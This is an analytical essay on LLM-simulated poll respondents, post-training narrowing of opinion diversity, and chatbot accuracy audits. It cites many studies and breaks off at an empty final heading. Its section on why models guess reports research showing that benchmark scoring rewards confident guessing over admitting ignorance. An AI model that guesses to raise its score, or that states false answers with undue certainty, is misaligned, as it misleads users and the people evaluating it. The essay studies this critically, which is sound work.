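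Predicting the result of an experiment may be easier in one respect than replacing a poll, because an experiment compares two groups and an error that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose that 40% of people support a tax when they read one argument for it and 46% when they read another. A model that predicts 55% and 61% overestimates support by 15 points but still gets the 6-point difference right. However, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites research in which models tended to overestimate the size of experimental effects, even when they predicted the direction correctly.

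Digital twins show a similar pattern. PSB Insights' *Digital twins, synthetic data, and how to not fool yourself*, a consultancy's summary of research at Columbia University, says that twins preserved general patterns in the population and the rough order of the results. The average correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it imitated was below 0.20. At 0.20, the twin's answers would account for about 4% of the variation between people. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports another study in which twins did not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they imitated.

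A firm with twenty possible slogans could sensibly use twins to discard the worst ten and then test the rest on people. It would lose little if the twins ranked two similar slogans in the wrong order. It should not use a twin to decide what a particular customer wants.

Researchers can also rule out some bad uses before paying for a large comparison with human answers. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three diagnostic tests for this. In one, subject experts check whether the simulated differences between groups match what they already know. If simulated young renters opposed new housing more than simulated older homeowners did, a housing researcher would have good reason to distrust the silicon sample. Passing the tests only justifies going on to the human comparison. A silicon sample that repeats familiar stereotypes might easily pass the expert check, and experts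 can't say what the right pattern is when opinion has just changed.

### Why a good prediction is not a measurement

Porter says the answer from a synthetic poll taken after a debate may be right, but "no voter actually gave it". This may not matter to someone who only wants to know who will win an election. Recht points out that forecasters can predict elections without interviewing anyone, using the president's approval rating, economic growth and which candidate holds the office. A silicon sample is a similar kind of forecast, and it is reasonable to judge it by how often it is right.

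A measurement has to depend on what people think at the time. Suppose a council announces on Monday that the bypass will cost twice as much as planned, and support falls from 60% to 45% by Wednesday. A poll taken on Wednesday would show the fall even if its sample was biased by a few points. A silicon sample would still show support near 60% if the model had no information about the announcement. Researchers could add the news to the prompt, and the model might then give a figure close to 45%, but they would have to poll residents to check it.

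This is also why a larger silicon sample doesn't help much. With a random sample of n people, the usual margin of error for a percentage near 50 is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

A poll's margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 people and about 0.3 with 100,000. A company could generate 100,000 synthetic respondents in an afternoon and report the smaller margin. But that margin only describes how far the result might be from the model's average over endless repetitions. If that average differs from public opinion by 8 points, the result will still be wrong by about 8 points. Verasight found that adding more digital twins barely improved accuracy.

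Polls of people also depend on statistical models, which pollsters use to correct for the many people who don't answer. Recht suspects that pollsters could rely on these models alone and still predict elections well. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, argues that traditional polling is dead and that pollsters should better explain the errors in its replacement. He is one of the researchers behind Verasight's reports, so he is not a defender of silicon samples. One of his examples is a poll that showed Chris Pappas winning New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary by 13 points, when the actual margin was 32.

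Some human polls also contain answers that no genuine respondent gave. Dimock describes "bogus respondents" in cheap online polls that anyone can join, including AI-run bots and people who answer carelessly for money. These respondents particularly distort estimates for young people and Hispanic adults. Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* (2026) warns that bad actors use AI to fake survey responses at scale. A cheap poll full of bots could well be less accurate than a carefully built silicon sample, so calling something a poll does not guarantee that it measures public opinion.

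These problems narrow the difference between polls and silicon samples but don't remove it. When a pollster weights 1,000 real answers, the result still changes if enough of those people change their minds. A pollster can also ask a follow-up question, discover that many people misunderstood the first one, and rewrite it. A synthetic respondent can produce a plausible misunderstanding too, but only a real person's misunderstanding shows that the wording is confusing people.

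Silicon samples also depend on human polls. Verasight fitted its synthetic electorate to Pew's figures on party identification, which came from interviews, and models learn about opinion partly from published surveys. If clients replaced most polls with silicon samples, the samples would probably become less accurate because models would have fewer recent surveys to learn from, and researchers would have fewer human results to check the samples against.

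Readers need to know whether a figure comes from a poll or a model. Bessette Pitney Text's *Why Polling Is Difficult This year* (2026) quotes Dimock as saying that more of the polls in circulation are completely synthetic, and that people have also shared entirely fabricated ones without disclosure. A seller can reduce the confusion by calling a silicon sample a forecast, naming the model and the date, and publishing its past errors on similar questions.

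With that information, a buyer can judge whether the prediction is good enough for their decision. A council planning a consultation on the bypass might use a silicon sample to find unclear questions and guess which objections will be common. But it has to ask residents before claiming that they support the road.

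## How much variety of opinion is lost?

Synthetic respondents often vary less than the people they imitate. Critics of language models fear a wider version of this problem, in which the answers people get, the texts they write and eventually their own opinions all become more alike. Variety can fall in four places:

- One model may give similar answers when many people ask it the same question.
- Different models may give answers similar to one another's.
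- People may write more similar texts when a model helps them.
- People may come to hold more similar views.

Evidence that a chatbot repeats the same opinion does not show that people hear fewer opinions, or that their own opinions become more alike. If one chatbot always favours a proposed bypass and another always opposes it, the town's residents still hear both views. A hundred residents might send the council similar balanced letters drafted by a chatbot, then vote as they would have anyway.

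### How researchers measure variety

The quickest method compares whole answers. A program turns each answer into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. If two answers have the embeddings a and b, their similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The method takes little computation, but the score depends on subject and style as well as opinion. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, compared the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory with the statement that he is not. The statements contradict each other, but their similarity was 0.94.

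Researchers can instead break answers into separate claims, group the claims that mean the same thing, and count the groups. This method counts the two statements about Shannon separately. But a simple count gives a claim that appears once in a thousand answers the same weight as one that appears in all of them.

Entropy takes account of how common each answer is. If p is the share of answers that fall into a group, the entropy H is:

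H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Entropy is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often calculate its exponential, e^H, called the effective number of answers. A source with an effective number of 3 is as varied as one that gives three answers equally often.

| How the answers divide | Distinct answers | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One answer every time | 1 | 1 |
| 99/1 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 60/40 | 2 | 1.96 |
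| 80/5/5/5/5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 30/10/20/10/30 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 20/20/20/20/20 | 5 | 5 |

A public that splits 30/10/20/10/30 on a survey question is about four and a half times as varied as a model that always picks the middle option.

### Why post-training narrows answers

Preference training rewards answers that raters like and penalises drift from the original model. It tries to maximise:

average reward − β × drift

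Here drift measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution for any one question:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the original model answers "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40%, "agree" earns 1 more point of reward than "disagree", and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of "agree" by exp(4), or about 55, which raises the share of "agree" answers to about 99%. The effective number of answers falls from 1.96 to 1.07.

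In the usual method of turning raters' choices into scores, a 1-point advantage for an answer means that raters chose it about 73% of the time. The 99% share for "agree" therefore came from a preference that was clear but far from unanimous. If the raters had preferred "disagree" by the same margin, its share would have risen from 40% to about 97%.

A stronger penalty slows this down. With β at 1, "agree" would rise only to about 80%. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single answer, which comes from maximising the average reward. A mixture of answers can never earn a higher average than the best answer alone.

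Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If raters like "agree" and "disagree" equally, the formula leaves the split at 60/40, and an answer that starts out a hundred times rarer than an equally rewarded one stays a hundred times rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the objective itself reduces diversity, whatever algorithm developers use.

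Raters may add to the problem by preferring familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour answers that were more likely under the original model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If this preference added β × ln(old probability) to each reward, training would square the old probabilities and then rescale them. A 60/40 split would become 69/31, the same change as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

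The models that score answers during training can also exaggerate small differences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers to open-ended requests. Scoring models matched these ratings less well when people considered the answers similar in quality or disagreed about them. A scoring model might therefore score one of two equally popular answers clearly higher, and training would then magnify the difference.

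Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that training on example answers does not inherently narrow the range of opinion, and that some models start out more varied than the human data they are meant to match. GX-Chen et al. rescaled the rewards so that all the high-scoring answers kept a substantial probability, and reported more variety without a loss of quality.

### What models stop mentioning

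A fall in variety could mean that a model has dropped nonsense or serious ideas. To examine what is lost, *Narrowing the Horizon* asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best or most promising answer to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings of the question 50 times each, and sorted the suggestions into 48 topics.

Renewable energy came up much more often after post-training. The odds that a large post-trained model would mention it were about 45 times those of a smaller base model. At that ratio, a topic that appeared in 10% of the base model's answers would appear in about 83% of the post-trained model's. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became rarer, although low-cost models from leading developers mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often.

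A test on poverty and homelessness had similar results. Post-trained models more often proposed a universal basic income or retraining for workers and less often proposed reforming pensions or the rules for landlords.

Part of this effect may come from how the questions are worded. One version asks for the best approach in a single sentence, which leaves little room for a second idea. The comparison still shows that post-training changes which idea the models give, with more answers about technology and fewer about reorganising the economy. Having the models brainstorm before they answered recovered some of the missing topics, and a model specialised in climate questions stayed closer to the base models' range.

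### The Copenhagen study

Base models are a convenient comparison, but few people use them. Wright and colleagues compared chatbots with web search, which people do use. The University of Copenhagen announced the results in September 2026 in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge*, warning of knowledge collapse. The paper is more encouraging about the direction of change.

The researchers tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025, from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family, Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family. They chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech, the Falklands War and K-pop. Of these, 125 were people and events connected with 12 countries. The study then had four steps:

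1. The researchers put each topic to each model in 200 wordings based on real users' requests, such as a request for an essay about it. This produced 1.7 million responses.
2. Another model broke the responses into about 70 million separate claims, working through three sentences at a time.
3. A program grouped claims that implied each other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" would join "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell", but not "The Berlin Wall fell", which leaves out the date.
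4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

It takes a larger sample to find the rare claims in a varied source than in a repetitive one, so equal samples would understate the difference between them. The researchers estimated how much of each source's full range of claims they had captured, then trimmed the samples to make that coverage comparable. The grouping of claims was good, but about 14% of the ungrouped claims they checked should have been in a group.

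The researchers searched Google for each topic and took claims from up to 40 of the top pages. The average effective number of claims per topic was 3,110 for the search results and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, which makes search 18.7% more varied. The university's announcement describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%. The 18.7% and 15.7% differences are both minimum estimates because the researchers captured less of the full range of claims in the search results than in GPT-5's answers.

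Measured by effective number, models became much more varied over three years in every family except Qwen. GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. When the researchers measured the same responses by embedding similarity, most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the differences between large and small models. A study's choice of measure can therefore determine whether it finds that models have become more varied.

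Letting models retrieve documents before answering also helped, raising the estimated average from about 940 claims to about 1,600, still only half the figure for search. The benefit was greater for topics connected with the United States than for those connected with many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the US region and found more varied documents on US topics. They warn that documents written by models could erase this benefit, which fits the results of *RAG Collapse*.

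Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so return more often to the same material. The models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than the local-language version for five of the eight countries tested, and matched the local-language version more closely for none. Someone who asks in English about a Brazilian politician may get the English-speaking world's account of that politician.

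These numbers describe what a whole population could find, and no individual reads 40 web pages or sends a chatbot 200 versions of a question. A person who clicks on one search result may well see fewer claims than a person who reads one long chatbot reply. The advantage of search is that different people can reach different pages.

The number of different claims in a source does not show how varied its opinions are. The date of an election and the name of a minister each add to this count, but nobody disagrees about them. A source could list thousands of facts about universal basic income and leave out every argument against it.

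### Do different models give the same answers?

People could protect themselves from one model's habits by using several models, but only if the models differ. Jiang and colleagues tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests of the kind real users make. They used more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, with 50 answers from each model to each request.

Individual models often gave similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

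In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a format whatever ideas they contain, so a score of 0.8 looks more extreme than it is when compared with the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72.

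This means the lowest cross-model average is about the same as the score for two different ideas. But only 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The convergence is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues also say that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

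Schaeffer and colleagues then had a model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river and only 13.6% a weaver. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers, but 132 of them offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the answers that settled on one, the effective number was only 1.9, and 85% used the river. The answers did not really form two clusters, but someone who wanted a single metaphor would usually have got the river.

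People might also favor the river, since it is among the oldest metaphors for time, but neither team measured how often humans choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but dropped them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Models' choice of metaphor is also a poor guide to their political opinions. They might all compare time to a river and still disagree about free childcare, or agree about it while using different metaphors. The leftward lean that most models share is better evidence that they converge on contested questions, although it describes the direction of their answers and not the range of their arguments.

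### Getting more variety out of a model

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) put 100 questions that invite opinions, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and economic systems, to seven models from seven companies under 19 conditions. Yao then extracted the separate opinions from each response and measured the average distance between their embeddings.

The easiest remedies, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives, had a negligible effect on the variety of opinion. The second result agrees with Peterson's finding that the word "diverse" did not help older models.

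Giving the model a role worked much better. Yao used 20 roles, each described in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." Together they increased the spread of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler remedies. More detail often did not help, and adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced the spread on three models, perhaps because a fuller description led them towards a stereotype. In a small blind test, human judges also tended to find the answers from the one-sentence roles broader, but the difference could have been due to chance.

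Every model also produced a wider range of opinions when Yao asked a neutral follow-up question, such as what other thoughts it had, even without a role. Discussions among five simulated people also produced a wider range than single answers, but roles added only 15% more categories of opinion in these discussions, compared with 82% in one-to-one conversations. The simulated people could read each other's contributions and tended to converge. About half the categories in each format were missing from the other, so using both gave the broadest coverage.

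A more specific request may increase variety when asking for "diverse" answers does not. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could have been due to chance. Some of the apparent gain in variety may also have been old ideas in new wording.

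Yao's results show that models can produce opinions missing from their default answers, but not whether anyone holds those opinions or how many people do. An implausible view counts as extra variety, and a set of 20 roles can cover every position while getting the size of each group wrong, as silicon samples often do. Most users also ask once, in their own words, rather than through 20 roles.

### When people write with a model

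Experiments on assisted writing come closer to measuring an effect on people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model post-trained on human feedback. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which reviews several such studies, reports that essays by different people became more alike when written with InstructGPT.

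Doshi and Hauser gave some writers access to a model's ideas for stories. These writers' stories were individually better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT to generate ideas felt more productive, but their ideas as a group became more similar. This loss of variety is hard to notice because each writer sees only their own improved text.

Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that a language model's involvement made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. The letters in a newspaper could therefore become simpler and more alike in style while still expressing the same range of opinions.

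*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured the positions people took when asked to write about whether money buys happiness, using a model to classify each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those who had none. When models edited existing essays about self-driving cars, the essays moved towards supporting the cars. Both the increase in neutral essays and the shift towards one side reduce the variety of opinion.

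The authors conclude that the happiness essays failed to convey what the writers thought. That is plausible, though people without a strong opinion may also have been more willing to leave the writing to the model. If the authors are right, the writers still held opinions that their essays left out, which is evidence against a loss of variety in people's views, at least in the short run.

Texts written by a chatbot can vary less than the opinions of the people who submit them, which matters for anyone who uses texts to judge public opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support free childcare and 40 oppose it, and all of them submit a neutral essay written by a chatbot. The effective number of positions is 1 in the essays but still 1.96 among the residents. A council that read only the essays would conclude that nobody felt strongly. Researchers would have to ask residents for their opinions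 before and after they used the chatbot to find out whether those opinions had converged.

### Lost variety and lost error

Defenders of language models can reply that some variety is not worth keeping. In the invented example of the crime figures, where the public split 60–40, a model that always answers "it fell" reduces the effective number of answers from 1.96 to 1 by removing only false answers. A model that always answers "it rose" causes the same reduction by removing the true answers, so no measure of variety can distinguish the two models.

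Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested this reply most directly in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They gave base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 short questions on controversial subjects, and had GPT-4 judge how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the post-trained answer covered. Most of the material that post-training dropped came from unhelpful answers. The base model usually said yes or no, while the post-trained model much more often presented both sides.

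Variety lost across answers can reappear within each answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the term Overton pluralism for a model whose single answer covers all the reasonable views, and distinguishes this from a model whose repeated answers match the distribution of views in a population. If researchers count whole answers, a model that gives everyone the same fair summary of both sides has an effective number of 1, but each of its users still sees more views than someone who gets a one-sided reply from a more varied model.

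Llama 2 is now old, and GPT-4 may have preferred the post-trained answers because it had been through similar training. Still, *Narrowing the Horizon* judged the quality of the missing material, which most of the other studies did not. It names the topics that became rarer and compares them with research on climate policy, where political and social change is a recognised part of the solution. Its measure cannot show whether a particular dropped suggestion was good, but readers can see that these topics were not just noise.

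The Copenhagen study can't separate lost variety from lost error because the researchers did not check whether the claims were true. Suppose all the claims were equally common, and 20% of those on the web pages were false but only 5% of GPT-5's were. Search and GPT-5 would then each offer about 2,490 true claims, and the gap between them would disappear. If the two had the same error rate, the gap would remain. Checking a random sample of claims from each source would show how much of the gap is due to error.

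Yao's study has a similar limit, since it counts implausible opinions along with reasonable ones. *Artificial Hivemind* is more informative because its requests had no single correct answer, and people often rated different answers similarly. A model that always compares time to a river, for example, reduces variety without correcting any mistakes.

For questions of value, a survey can show which opinions a model's answers leave out. The near-certain approval of Joe Biden from text-davinci-003 omitted the disapproval that many Americans had expressed, which was not a factual error for the model to correct. Giving everyone the same verdict on free childcare would likewise omit a position that no evidence has ruled out, but giving everyone the same summary of both sides would not.

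## Are the answers more accurate, and can they be checked?

Losing a variety of answers does no harm if the lost answers are wrong, so it matters how often models and the public are right. The best test would be to ask a representative sample of people and current chatbots the same factual questions. Few researchers have done this, and most of the evidence comes from audits of chatbots alone.

### People and models on the same questions

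Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that campaigns against misconceptions about the world, has put 365 factual questions related to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to chatbots, as Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling describe in *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*. *Factfulness, Inquiry & Global Ignorance*, a teaching guide from the school WAB, reports that chatbots far outperformed people on Gapminder's quiz in early 2025, though their answers still contained some misconceptions.

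The choice of questions gave the chatbots an advantage. Gapminder's chart of the results, the *Artificial Worldview Benchmark*, describes them as questions people generally get wrong. Suppose the majority answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a model also answers 60% correctly, whether or not the majority gets them right. If a researcher keeps only the 40 questions the majority gets wrong, the model gets 24 of them right and the majority gets none.

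Surveys of public misperception have the same problem. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) surveyed Americans about six common economic misconceptions. Such misconceptions are chosen because many people hold them, so the answers can't show how often the public is right in general. One item also included a recommendation for what the federal government should do when it faces financial difficulties, and evidence alone can't prove a recommendation right or wrong.

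Audits of chatbots use different questions and count errors differently. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. If a survey found that 36% of adults held some false belief about elections, it would be counting people who were wrong about one fact, while the audit counts answers with a mistake anywhere in them. An answer that makes 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Comparing the two percentages therefore wouldn't show whether chatbots or the public are more accurate about elections.

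It is easier to compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use to look something up. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes one such test, which the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One was that Ukraine had damaged its own historic monastery. They wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story, then put all 30 to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

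The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though a search could pass with one sound article among several bad ones.

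Search engines' AI summaries did worse than their links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's usually didn't. Far more Americans see these summaries than get news from chatbots, so the less reliable product probably reaches more people. Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the results as overall error rates, but it doesn't affect the comparison, because every product was tested on the same questions.

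*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, found a similar pattern on domestic subjects. It tested leading chatbots with the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on topics including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive topics, but models sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

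These results, along with Hausfather's experience of chatbots on settled science, suggest that models are better than the public at avoiding well-known misconceptions. Models seem weaker on recent changes and local rules. Most of the public may not know about these either, but the people affected often do.

### What can be wrong with a claim

A claim can be hard to rely on without being false. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected many examples in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The first three rows of the table come from that report, and the last uses free childcare as an example.

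| Kind of claim | Example | What a reader finds on checking |
|---|---|---|
| False | Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy | The law neither prohibits nor permits it |
| Unsupported | Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page but gave no link | Nothing to open, although the claim may be true |
| Citation does not back it | ChatGPT cited a page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle for the claim that Francis was the first Latin American pope | A true claim and an irrelevant page |
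| No evidence could settle it | The state owes every family free childcare | Relevant facts, but none that decides the matter |

Some claims fall between these categories. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics. Later elections might make that more or less plausible, but whether it is true also depends on what counts as a turning point. The answer would have been more useful if it had attributed the judgement to someone and given their reasons.

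A claim's truth and its citation need separate checks, because a citation can fail to support a true claim or accurately reflect a source that is wrong. NPR reports that research at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated, so the figure mainly measures whether readers can check claims against the cited sources.

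### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' methods teach models to guess. As an example, they asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Learning to predict text causes some of these errors even if all of the text is true. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern links people's names to their birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models probably make similar errors about many local facts, such as the result of a council vote that only one newspaper reported.

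Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the tests that developers compete on usually discourage this. They award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

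They propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so the expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. An error loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2. With a 3-point penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so the model does better to say it doesn't know.

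Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. For the remaining 30, the first model responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits ignorance | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Always guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

The guessing model scores higher on the usual measure, although nearly a quarter of its answers are false. Developers who choose between models by this score will tend to pick the one that misleads users more often.

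Web search lets a model look up some of the information it lacks, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing useful. Search may also have made chatbots more likely to answer. According to BBC/EBU, NewsGuard found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had begun searching the web. The share of answers containing false information nearly doubled over that year, to 35%.

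That implies an earlier rate of about 18% of all questions, or roughly 26% of the questions the chatbots answered at the time. So the rise from 18% to 35% exaggerates how much worse the answers became. The chatbots may previously have declined the harder questions.

Guessing may also make models' mistakes different from the public's. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can recognise. Raters have a much harder time recognising an invented date or vote count.

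### Measuring overconfidence

A wrong answer is less harmful if the model admits that it is unsure. Researchers measure this with calibration error. They sort a model's claims into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its claims that are true. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |share true − stated confidence|

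Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence. If 35 of the first group (70%) and 30 of the second (60%) are true, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 0 percentage points. Each group is half of the claims, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points.

A low calibration error doesn't make the confidence figures useful. In this example, 65 of the 100 claims are true, so the model could get a calibration error of zero by giving 65% confidence to every claim. Readers would then know how often to expect a mistake, but not which claims to check.

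*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, partly because training with human feedback rewards confident replies. Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a percentage in ordinary conversation, so readers have to judge it from the wording. In the BBC/EBU study, chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the reviewers often found their tone too certain. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, but when one broadcaster asked Gemini why astronauts had been stuck in space, it called the story a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

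### What the news audits found

In the BBC/EBU audit, one of the largest of its kind, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from their audiences' searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

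They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant inaccuracy, between 18% and 22%, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with no more than 24% for any of the others. Among answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

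The results also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48% of those about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The chatbots did worst on changing stories and on questions that mixed facts with opinions, as many contested questions do.

BBC/EBU did not apply the same test to human journalism, so nobody knows how many of the broadcasters' own articles would have passed. It acknowledges that all media organisations make errors of this kind, but argues that they also have processes for correcting them, which is an important difference. The reviewers may have been strict, because they were judging how chatbots had used their own employers' work. Each question also included an instruction to use the relevant broadcaster's material where possible, which few ordinary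 users would add.

Chatbots have probably improved since then. The BBC's part of the audit found significant problems in 37% of answers, down from 51% about six months earlier. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but that figure is for the free chatbots of summer 2025.

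*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher accuracy on a narrower task. For two weeks in February, the researchers turned each day's BBC News articles in six languages into multiple-choice questions. They put 2,100 of these to six chatbots with web search. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. In a separate one-day test, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options.

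All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. They could read Hindi but often failed to find the article behind the question and relied on English sources instead. In one case described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English site that put the figure at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

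The researchers marked this as an error because they judged answers against the BBC's articles. About a third of all the errors involved a source on the same topic that gave different facts, and in some of those cases the BBC might have been wrong. Like the broadcasters' audit, the study did not test the accuracy of the journalism it used as the standard.

Suzgun and colleagues also made one detail false in some of the questions, as someone who misremembered the news might. Four leading chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions. With the false details, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. These results look much worse than the chatbots' performance on foreign propaganda, perhaps because fact-checkers had already written about the propaganda stories, while no one had corrected details that the researchers had just invented.

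Some other alarming figures combine mild faults with serious ones. Forum AI's study found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, well over twice the share with a factual error. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* also combines both levels of fault in one figure, for health advice from five chatbots. Such totals are useful to a developer who wants to fix every fault, but they are a poor guide to how often a reader will come away believing something false.

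### Do readers notice?

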